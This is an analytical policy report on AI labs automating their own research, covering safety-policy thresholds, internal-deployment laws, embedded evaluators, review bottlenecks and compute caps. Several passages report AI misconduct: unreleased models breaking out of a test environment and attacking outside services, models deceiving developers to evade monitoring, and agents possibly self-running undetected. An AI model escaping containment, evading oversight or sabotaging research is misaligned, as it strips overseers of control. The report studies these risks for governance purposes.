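*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, compares successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the financial document in which the company declared that it had met the threshold. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it once and that it might imminently meet the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it believed, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

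Both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is a strength of the policy, since benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished, and a lab that waited for them would always respond late. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because METR could not publish the ones it was shown and the prospectus does not identify the future models, their expected effect or their dates.

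Two days after the declaration, Zinner found no separate announcement of it, and Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Much of the required response was already under way. Anthropic had launched its security moonshots by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the jailbreak-finding goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties for biological weapons filters.

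The declaration may not mean that Anthropic has a "highly capable" model in the policy's sense. That term applies to a particular model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not. If no model qualifies, the stricter rule on outside review does not apply yet. That rule covers any Risk Report that deals with a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Reports are due every three to six months, so the next one should appear by mid-February 2027. The first promise in Appendix A is easier to trigger, because a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop" is enough. But that promise also requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, and Anthropic has not announced any.

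The steps that did affect Anthropic's plans came from outside its policy, which does not require them when the threshold is crossed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. A pause in releases alone does not limit work inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, also describes a delay in training the next model and an experiment with a 14-day wait before new models work on capabilities research.

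Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted that if a model crossed a threshold on a technicality and seemed harmless, a frontier lab would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did narrow its threshold in July, but then declared the narrower one met when it could have called the evidence unclear. The prediction therefore looks too harsh about Anthropic's willingness to declare a threshold met. Whether it was right about how Anthropic would respond can't be judged until Anthropic publishes the reports it has promised.

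### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either from an AI agent that is better than human research scientists, or from a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI's example of this pace is making the improvement from o1 to o3 in about four weeks.

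The Critical trigger is far less sensitive than Anthropic's. It requires five years of progress at the baseline pace to fit into one, which in Anthropic's example would be a gain of about 59,000× (9⁵) instead of 81× (9²). A lab could work at two or three times its baseline speed indefinitely without reaching the Critical trigger. The High trigger is more sensitive than Anthropic's, because giving every researcher a good assistant might not even double the pace of progress.

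At the High threshold, OpenAI requires strong security against theft of the model, which is an anti-proliferation safeguard. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This is the most explicit duty to stop in the three companies' policies, and it would be an internal limit while it lasted. But OpenAI writes the standard, so it decides how long the halt lasts. The framework also leaves unclear whether staff could keep using the model for other research during the halt. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight.

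OpenAI may also loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's statement that it cannot commit alone, though OpenAI again judges whether it has met them.

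The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. If "any" means at least one, the automation level is in one respect easier to meet than Anthropic's replacement trigger, which covers the entire research staff rather than a single type of team. If "any" means every team, the two are close. Google's cost limit is much stricter than Anthropic's.

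Each level has a recommended degree of security on RAND's five-step scale, which ranks defences by the attackers they could hold off. The acceleration level calls for the third step, aimed at stopping organised criminals and insiders, and the automation level for the fourth, aimed at stopping most operations by the leading state hackers. Google says it is concerned that someone who stole such a model and had enough computers could use it to build far more powerful ones. The model's owner already has the computers and could do the same, but the security levels guard only against theft.

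The September 2025 revision came closer to an internal limit by extending Google's safety case review to large-scale internal deployment of models at the advanced machine-learning levels. Google had already required a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptable, before releasing a model that had reached one of its levels. Waiting for this review could slow research, but Google's own committees conduct it, and the framework sets no minimum time. Google has also warned that its adoption of these precautions may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

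Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro reached neither of the machine-learning levels in its framework. OpenAI judged in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was below its High threshold for self-improvement. Both companies have since released much stronger models, and both revise their frameworks often, so these findings and definitions may be out of date.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set thresholds for cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but none for automated research, even if models replaced the company's whole research staff. Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical cyber, chemical or biological risk if it could not reduce that risk.

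### The collective-action defence

Anthropic defends its retreat from unilateral commitments as a response to a collective-action problem. It argues that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful lab stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the lab would lose its influence and its access to the frontier models that safety research depends on. Anthropic admitted in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

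A company can also argue that a promise it would break under pressure is worse than no promise, because others may have relied on it. By that standard, Anthropic's current policy is more honest than the old one. It separates what the company intends to do from what it thinks the industry should do, and it requires the company to admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if rivals' models pose the same risk.

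Critics answer that a safety policy is most useful when it has become hard to comply with. Mowshowitz wants labs to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. If a company reinterprets a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient, nobody has reason to rely on it, including the company's own staff.

The defence can also cause the race it describes. Suppose two labs each promise to adopt strong precautions once there is strong evidence that the other has done so. Even if both promises are sincere, neither lab acts, because each is waiting for the other. Conditional promises work better if they take effect together, for instance on a fixed date once every lab has signed and outsiders can check them. Appendix A has no such mechanism. It can keep Anthropic's precautions from falling behind those of careful competitors, but it cannot get any lab to act first.

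Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. He also reads it as treating a slowdown as something the whole industry has to do. Amodei had urged the industry to slow its pace in September, in the middle of the period in which METR found that Anthropic's own pace had doubled. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, draws this contrast. Amodei's appeal may well be sincere, but a company with so much to gain from speed is badly placed to judge, alone and mostly on secret evidence, whether its rivals really force it to continue.

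The collective-action argument is strongest against a long pause by one lab. It is much weaker against a short delay or a modest cut in research compute, which would have little effect on a leading lab's position. Anthropic's decisions of 30 November suggest that it could accept some delay without waiting for other labs. However, it chose those delays at the time and had not committed to them in advance. The October roadmap may lead to a firmer commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy framework on the speed of AI research, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough.

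### Triggers, responses and their classes

| Company and trigger | Response | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles plausibly because of automation | Security projects and better jailbreak testing | Anti-proliferation safeguard |
| Anthropic: the same triggers | Logging, alignment assessments, and published reports with outside review | Oversight measure |
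| Anthropic: a highly capable model exists or is imminent, with clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone | Would slow research, but Anthropic can end it alone |
| Anthropic: strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions match theirs | Would slow research, but Anthropic can end it alone |
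| OpenAI, High: the equivalent of a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Strong security against theft | Anti-proliferation safeguard |
| OpenAI, Critical: full automation, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards | Would slow research, but OpenAI can end it alone |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level: AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Third-step security, plus a safety case before large-scale internal use | Safeguard, plus oversight with a possible wait |
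| Google DeepMind, automation level: full automation of any AI research team's work at similar cost | Fourth-step security, plus a safety case before large-scale internal use | Safeguard, plus oversight with a possible wait |
| Meta, 2025 framework: no trigger for automated research | None | None |

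## Monitoring and outside evaluation of AI use inside a lab

Companies have adopted some oversight measures voluntarily, and governments have begun to require others. Governments were late to address internal use of AI because most AI rules were written with product releases in mind.

### Why release rules miss internal use

Suppose a lab finishes a model in January, starts using it for research in February and releases it in June. A rule that requires safety tests before release would allow four months of untested internal use, and would require no tests if the lab never released the model.

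The US government has mostly tested models with their release in mind. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May because officials wanted to understand powerful models before they reached the market. By then, the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to its parent agency, NIST. Some covered unreleased models, which is better than testing at launch, but the companies take part voluntarily.

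In July 2026, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the order of events supports it.

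Apollo had published the first full statement of the problem, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues), in April 2025. The paper argued that a lab whose model can do AI research gains more than its rivals each time it improves that model, and so has a growing reason to keep the model to itself. Rules that apply at release would then cover less and less of what matters. The paper also said that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent at the time.

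In most of the more than 20 American and European legal texts that Stix and colleagues reviewed, however, "deploy" could be read more broadly than public release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use, so regulators might have had more authority than they used. Stix and colleagues also looked at rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which often restrict who may handle a substance inside the organisation developing it.

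They recommended that companies test models for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of their own) before internal use, limit access to people who need it, set up two internal oversight bodies, give governments confidential reports on internal models, and work with governments to plan for emergencies. The testing and access rules could slow research somewhat. The other recommendations would mainly increase the number of people who knew what was going on.

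### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. A developer must therefore publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but not for a model it uses only internally. Separate provisions cover internal use by developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The frameworks must also describe how the developers review their precautions when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

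These developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must report serious incidents to the office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

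New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to the California law, including by requiring developers to cover internal use in their published frameworks. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

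Neither state requires a developer to get permission before using a model internally, or to wait until someone has read the summary. A lab could report that its new model was doing most of its research and continue that work the same day.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties depend on a model being placed on the EU market. The act exempts research and development before that point. Under recital 97, in the preamble, the duties for models should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that building the next commercial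 model is essential to a product, but the act doesn't settle this. A model used only for research at a California lab would be a hard case.

The code of practice that accompanies the act goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, starting before release. The report they submit on a model must describe how they have used it and expect to use it, including to develop other models. This comes close to requiring companies to disclose their use of models to automate research, although the report is usually due only when the model reaches the market.

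### Logs, tests and reports

A central log of AI work on AI development would record which model acted, who or what instructed it, what code it changed and which experiments it started. Anthropic has made such a log one of its policy goals. Logging suits AI agents better than people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents leave detailed traces as they work, and that continuous monitoring is feasible for agents but would be unacceptable for employees. But if a thousand agents each produce 50 pages of records a day, nobody will read all 50,000 pages, so the lab has to search them with another AI system and send people the suspicious parts.

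Safety testing of a new model can delay a lab's research only if researchers must wait for the results before using it. A week of testing then delays their work by up to a week, or longer if the model fails. A lab that writes its own tests can also shorten them.

Outsiders can learn about internal models they cannot use from reports on them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of agents used inside their companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the evaluators had access to each company's most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. The evaluators concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without anyone's knowledge. No earlier outside assessment had covered internal use at four leading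 companies in this way, and the study did not require any of them to stop work.

### When human review becomes a brake

Requiring a person to approve AI-written changes can slow a lab a great deal. In a hypothetical lab, agents write 1,000 changes to the research code each day. The lab has 100 people qualified to review them, and each can carefully read eight a day.

Suppose a lab's AI agents write 1,000 changes a day and its reviewers can read 800. If the lab only logs the changes, all 1,000 go ahead. If a person must read every change first, 800 go ahead and the other 200 join a queue that grows daily. If a better model then raises output to 3,000 changes a day, logging still delays none of them, but review delays 2,200, or 73%. The same review rule becomes stricter when the agents get faster and the reviewers don't.

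Research would slow by less than 73%, since the lab would send the most promising changes to review first. It might not slow at all, because review slows research only when reviewers are scarcer than anything else the research depends on. If the lab has enough chips to test only 700 changes a day, 800 reviews are more than it needs.

Human reviewers may already be scarce at Anthropic, which added its automated reviewer when people could no longer keep up with the code. That was a reasonable way to catch more bugs, but it also shows how a lab under pressure would turn to automated review if it were free to relax a requirement for human review.

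A binding rule would have to close several loopholes. The lab could bundle ten changes into one, or have an AI summarise each change and let a person approve the summary in a minute. It could also let managers waive review for urgent work and then classify most work as urgent. A regulator could limit how much code one person may approve per day and ban waivers. It could check whether reviewers were reading the changes by adapting a method that Chan and colleagues propose for testing oversight systems, in which evaluators tell a model to sabotage research in a controlled setting and count how often someone notices.

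Hiring more reviewers would ease the delay legitimately, though slowly. The people best able to judge a change to a training system are mostly the researchers who would otherwise be designing the next one, so each hour of review takes an hour away from research. Chan and colleagues add that people who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. The number of competent reviewers could then shrink as the queue grows.

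How much a real lab would slow down depends on numbers that labs seldom publish, such as how long a careful review takes and what share of changes gets one. Such a rule would also slow safety research, which uses the same agents and code, unless the regulator exempted it. But an exemption would give the lab a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access like an employee's, instead of receiving a finished model to test. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation in September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

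Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and talk directly to staff. This improves on the access METR had for its eleven-week study of research speed at the company, most of which took place before the new arrangement. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models for that study.

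*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information. In the study of research speed, METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's four-company pilot lost almost nothing important beyond what the report itself noted, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence on its own acceleration. Labs seem more willing to show outsiders how they supervise their agents than how quickly those agents are improving the next model.

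Amodei's September commitment gives the evaluators the job of verifying that the company keeps its safety promises, reporting incidents, and helping to assess models and training processes. It doesn't include the power to halt a training run or take a model away from researchers.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, doesn't create one either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. Directors could decide that a fix requires a delay, but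 that would be their choice. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, a month before the METR team began working inside Anthropic. Gyges objected that METR is too small, that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The comparison is weak on the question of authority, because a bank supervisor has the backing of a government and cannot be dismissed by the bank.

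Gyges went too far, though, in suggesting that the plan looked like an attempt to evade oversight. In November METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company had said they were below, so METR was not too close to the company to contradict it. The objection about authority still stands, and it will matter most if an evaluator finds something Anthropic would rather not act on.

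Funding is also a problem because Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, a consultancy that also helps businesses adopt AI. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

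### What oversight adds when it slows nothing

Outside evaluation has already made a company's statements more accurate. METR criticised the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report, then said it expected the company to revise the public text along the lines of changes METR had already reviewed. Brinsa recounts that METR, which had read both the public and private versions of the August report, suggested that describing the acceleration as "roughly two" would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. Outsiders who had read only the public version could not have made that correction.

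Oversight also makes limits enforceable. Suppose a law capped the share of a lab's chips that could be used for research, or barred the use of a new model in research for two weeks. Without records, only the lab would know whether a job was an experiment or a service for customers, or which model had written the code. With a complete log, an inspector could check a hundred jobs at random, and an embedded evaluator could ask the people who ran them. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" in the September passage that Gyges quotes. The outline for legislation that he published in November lists embedded evaluators and speed limits against full recursive self-improvement as separate principles.

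### Quantities worth reporting

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation and its effects. Three quantities would be most useful to a regulator trying to determine whether a lab was using AI to speed up its own AI development.

The share of computing power that goes to research shows how much the lab is investing in its next model. It is most useful when the lab breaks it down into experiments, large training runs and the work of AI agents, because automation should shift chips towards the agents. A related figure is computing's share of all research spending. If a lab spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff, that share is 80%. If the computing bill rises to $9 billion while pay stays the same, the share rises to 90%. More expensive chips would have the same effect, so this figure is not enough on its own.

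AI's share of research work is harder to measure. The share of code that AI writes is easy to count but reveals little about who is directing the research. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time and how far AI is involved in major decisions, such as which training runs to start. They also suggest that labs keep lists of the actions their AI systems may take without human approval. Such a list takes little work to compile, and a regulator could compare it with the previous year's to see which actions no longer need human approval. The list would also show where a rule on human review would apply.

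The gap between internal and public models can be measured as the time from when researchers start using a model to when the public can. But if progress speeds up, the gap in ability grows even when the gap in time stays the same. If the pace doubles, a model held back for three months is as far ahead of public models as one held back for six months was before. The gap also makes outside measurement unreliable. In August 2026, IFP found that Anthropic's own benchmarking pointed to faster progress, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking did not yet show it. Anthropic's decision in November to pause general releases of new frontier models could widen the gap, since some research inside the company continues.

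Labs regard much of this information as a trade secret. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, including how labs divide their computing power, and perhaps publish only industry totals. The public could see from these totals whether AI research as a whole was speeding up, but a regulator checking one lab against a limit would need that lab's own figures and a way to confirm them. When Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divides its computing power, METR had no power to require it.

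## Caps on the computing power used for research

A law could set how a lab divides its computing power, instead of only requiring the lab to report the division. A cap on research compute would cover experiments and AI research agents as well as training, whereas better-known proposals limit only training. The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, for example, covered the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

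### What a limit on one training run leaves free

The final training run for a released model uses a small part of a lab's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that part at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (training data that AI models write) and models the companies never released. The estimates have wide error bars and measure money, not computing operations, but final runs were a minority of spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size and business model.

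OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. If a rule had cut those runs to a tenth of their size, the company could have moved the other $450 million to experiments and run 10% more of them. A lab with AI research agents could keep all of its agents working under such a rule.

The experiments would also weaken the limit over time by making software more efficient. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines a proposed treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If software became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run at that limit would produce a model that once needed nine times as much computing.

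A limit on single runs holds back some research, because some ideas work only at large scale. For example, the blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that nobody could have made reasoning models work at the size of GPT-2, however many experiments they ran. A very large run is also hard to disguise, so felipecalerof would keep a limit on single runs as a backstop and put the main limit on a company's total research compute.

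A cap on the total computing power used for research has to define research by its purpose, because the type of computation is a poor guide. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference (running a trained model) for outside users from inference that a lab uses internally as part of a longer training programme. For example, when a lab has a model attempt a million problems and then trains it on its best attempts, all of the computation is research, even though most of it is inference.

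### Minimums for customers and for published safety research

*How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative plan published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets the cap indirectly. It would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A lab with 100,000 chips would have at most 5,000 for its own experiments, research agents and training runs.

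The group would impose the full minimums at about the point where AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. The government would then adjust the minimums as it measured how fast models were improving. A customer minimum of 100% would halt all frontier training, so it could serve as a stopgap until better rules were ready.

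Only outside customers count toward the 70%, so a lab that wanted to evade the requirement would try to disguise research as customer service. It could have another company run its model on millions of programming problems and sell the best answers back as training data, and the chips used would count as serving a customer. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid labs from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on data from their customers' use, and would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee so they could check compliance. A lab might also split into several companies, each with its own allowance, so felipecalerof wants any company-level cap to apply to the combined total for related companies.

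Stockpiling is harder to prevent. A lab that expects a cap can spend the months before it generating training data, then use that data once research compute is scarce. The stockpile helps only once, and the lab still needs compute to train on it, but it could considerably weaken the cap's effect in the first months.

### Why the plan relies on publication

Much research makes models both safer and more capable, such as work on getting them to follow instructions more reliably. A regulator who had to classify every project as safety or capabilities research would know less about each one than the lab, and the lab would benefit whenever a doubtful case was decided in its favor. IFP's version of pacing faces a similar difficulty because it starts by specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks.

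The AI Futures Project replaces that judgement with the easier one of whether the lab has published its code and results. A lab could still use its safety allocation to improve capabilities, but it would pay for all of the work and its competitors would share the benefit.

Suppose one of four similar labs spends $100 million on experiments that reveal how to save $150 million on a training run. If it keeps the method secret, it gains $50 million and an advantage over the other three. If it has to publish, it still gains $50 million, but each of its rivals gains $150 million, which leaves it $100 million behind each of them.

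This deterrent depends on rivalry, so it would be weaker for a lab that has far more chips than its rivals and could therefore make more use of a published method. Publication also works against anti-proliferation safeguards, because any advance in capabilities that comes out of the safety allocation reaches every other developer, including those abroad.

The rule could also make safety research less useful, because a lab would hesitate to run safety experiments on its newest algorithms if it then had to reveal them. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's architecture, and would let researchers ask auditors for more. It suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even if the lab spent it all on capabilities, and raising it towards 25% once the rules worked. Even then, the group expects some leakage. In its modelling,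 the published research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of the lab's compute would, which in effect gives the lab 10% for capabilities.

### How much a cut would slow a lab

A lab that loses 90% of its research compute slows down by less than a factor of ten, because it still has its researchers and existing software. It can also keep improving that software, though more slowly.

The calculation uses the growth law from the section on how AI speeds up research, together with a rule for how training adds up. Let E, the effective compute of the lab's best model, stand for its capability. E is all the training the model has had, with each unit of computing counting for more if the lab had better software when it used it. Then:

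increase in E per year = T × S

growth rate of S = R / S^β

- T is the computing power that goes to training.
- S is software efficiency, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.
- R is research effort. Compute enters it with the exponent α, so a lab with a tenth of the experiment compute has 1/10^α of the research effort, if labour stays the same.
- k is the size of the cut. A tenfold cut means k = 10, and the lab applies it equally to training and experiments.
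- N is the slowdown, meaning how many times longer the lab takes to get from one level of capability to the next.

The growth rate of E is T × S / E. If S grows faster than E, this rate rises, and if S grows more slowly, it falls, so with a constant T the two growth rates end up close together. Setting them equal gives T × S / E = R / S^β, which rearranges to:

S^(1+β) = R × E / T

When a lab that has had the cut reaches the same E as a lab that has not, its software must be better, because it has much less hardware. The cut divides T by k and R by k^α, so the right-hand side is larger by a factor of k^(1−α). Its software is therefore k^((1−α)/(1+β)) times as efficient as that of the lab without the cut.

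Its rate of progress, T × S / E, has lost a factor of k from the hardware and regained the factor from the better software. The net slowdown is:

N = k / k^((1−α)/(1+β)) = k^((α+β)/(1+β))

The formula gives sensible results at both extremes of β. When β is very large, software barely improves, so nothing makes up for the lost hardware and N approaches k. When β is close to zero, better software does not get harder to find, so the lab can use it to make up for lost training hardware. N then approaches k^α, which reflects only the loss of research effort.

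For illustration, take α = 0.6 and β = 0.8. The exponent is 1.4 / 1.8, or about 0.78, and a tenfold cut slows the lab by 10^0.78, or about 6 times. Published simulations with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which draw the uncertain values many times over, also give a median of about 6, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. The agreement confirms nothing, because other reasonable values give other answers:

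| α | β | Slowdown from a tenfold cut | Slowdown from a sixfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 4.7 |

Most of the range in the simulations comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. The other important input, how much research effort depends on experiment compute, is based on a poll of AI researchers.

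A cap should cover both training and experiments, because cutting only one slows the lab less. By the same method, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.8, a tenfold cut to training alone slows the lab by a factor of about 2.8, and a tenfold cut to experiments alone by about 2.2. Cutting both multiplies the two effects, giving the full factor of 6.

N describes the pace after the lab has adjusted. On the first day of a tenfold cut, progress falls to a tenth of its old pace, because the lab has a tenth of the training hardware and the same software as the day before. It then recovers towards a sixth of the old pace. The formula can overstate the lab's progress because it treats training as one continuous run. If a new design forced the lab to retrain a model from scratch, doing so on a tenth of the hardware would take much longer.

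The calculation's least realistic assumption is that a cap leaves labour unchanged. AI research agents run on the same chips, so a cap would reduce their number too. In the extreme case where AI does all the research and research effort is proportional to its inputs, a k-fold cut makes every step take k times as long, whatever α and β are. If the cap counts the agents' chips, this partly answers the worry that it would be weakest where AI labour can replace compute. Such a cap would delay a software explosion but not prevent it. In the simulations, the slowdown is less than tenfold even with extensive automation, because simulated research effort rises less than proportionally with experiment compute.

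The AI Futures Project concedes that people would keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute even if the customer minimum were 100%. Under a looser cap, such gains would let the lab run more research agents on the chips it had left. The formula also doesn't account for researchers designing experiments that need less compute when they are short of it.

### From 60% of compute to 10%

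The effect of the proposed minimums depends on how much compute a lab already devotes to research. Using figures reported by The Information, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so research took about 60% of the total. That share may have grown since. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serving customers.

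If a cap lowered the effective research share from 60% to 10%, k would be 6 and, with the illustrative values, N would be about 4. If the share started at two-thirds, N would be about 4.4. These are shares of spending, which only approximates computing power, and other labs may divide their spending differently.

A fourfold slowdown is large. In an example from the AI Futures Project, AI takes 1.5 years at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming the best human experts at almost every mental task. At a quarter of that speed, it would take six years.

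That figure assumes that the lab stops adding chips. A minimum share does not prevent the lab from adding them, and customer revenue would help pay for more. If the lab's total computing power triples every year, a tenth of it will exceed the original research compute after about 1.6 years. From then on, the lab has at least as much research hardware as it would have had 1.6 years earlier without the cap, and better software and models than when the cap began, so it never falls more than 1.6 years behind. The advance in the example would take at most about three years instead of six.

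Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a related conclusion with a different model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that AI can complete with a given reliability. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, so halving one halves the other. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, they project that AI will first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than on the existing trend.

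They checked only one prediction of the model, against two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a good fit that they do not consider decisive. They also assume that experiment compute alone drives software progress, which rules out a software-only explosion from the start. But both calculations suggest that a single cut causes only a limited delay if compute then grows as fast as before. For a lasting effect, a regulator would have to keep raising the customer minimum or cap the amount of research compute. felipecalerof favours a cap on the amount, which could rise each year at a rate the regulator controls.

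### Where the extra time falls

The AI Futures Project raises an objection to its own plan. A constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but that time would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and better AI systems can help with safety research.

For example, suppose that without a cap, AI would take two years to pass through an early stage and three months to pass through a later, more dangerous one. A cap that slowed progress fourfold would add six years to the early stage but only nine months to the later one, when society would most need the extra time.

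A regulator could start with a loose cap and tighten it as models improved, but a government that waits may recognise the dangerous stage too late or lose the will to act. The AI Futures Project also sees some value in slowing development early. If labs cannot yet protect their models from theft, keeping those models less capable for longer limits what thieves can get. Its members disagree about whether aggressive limits would be worthwhile today, but all of them would try a moderate version now, such as a safety minimum of 5% to 20%, to learn how to run one.

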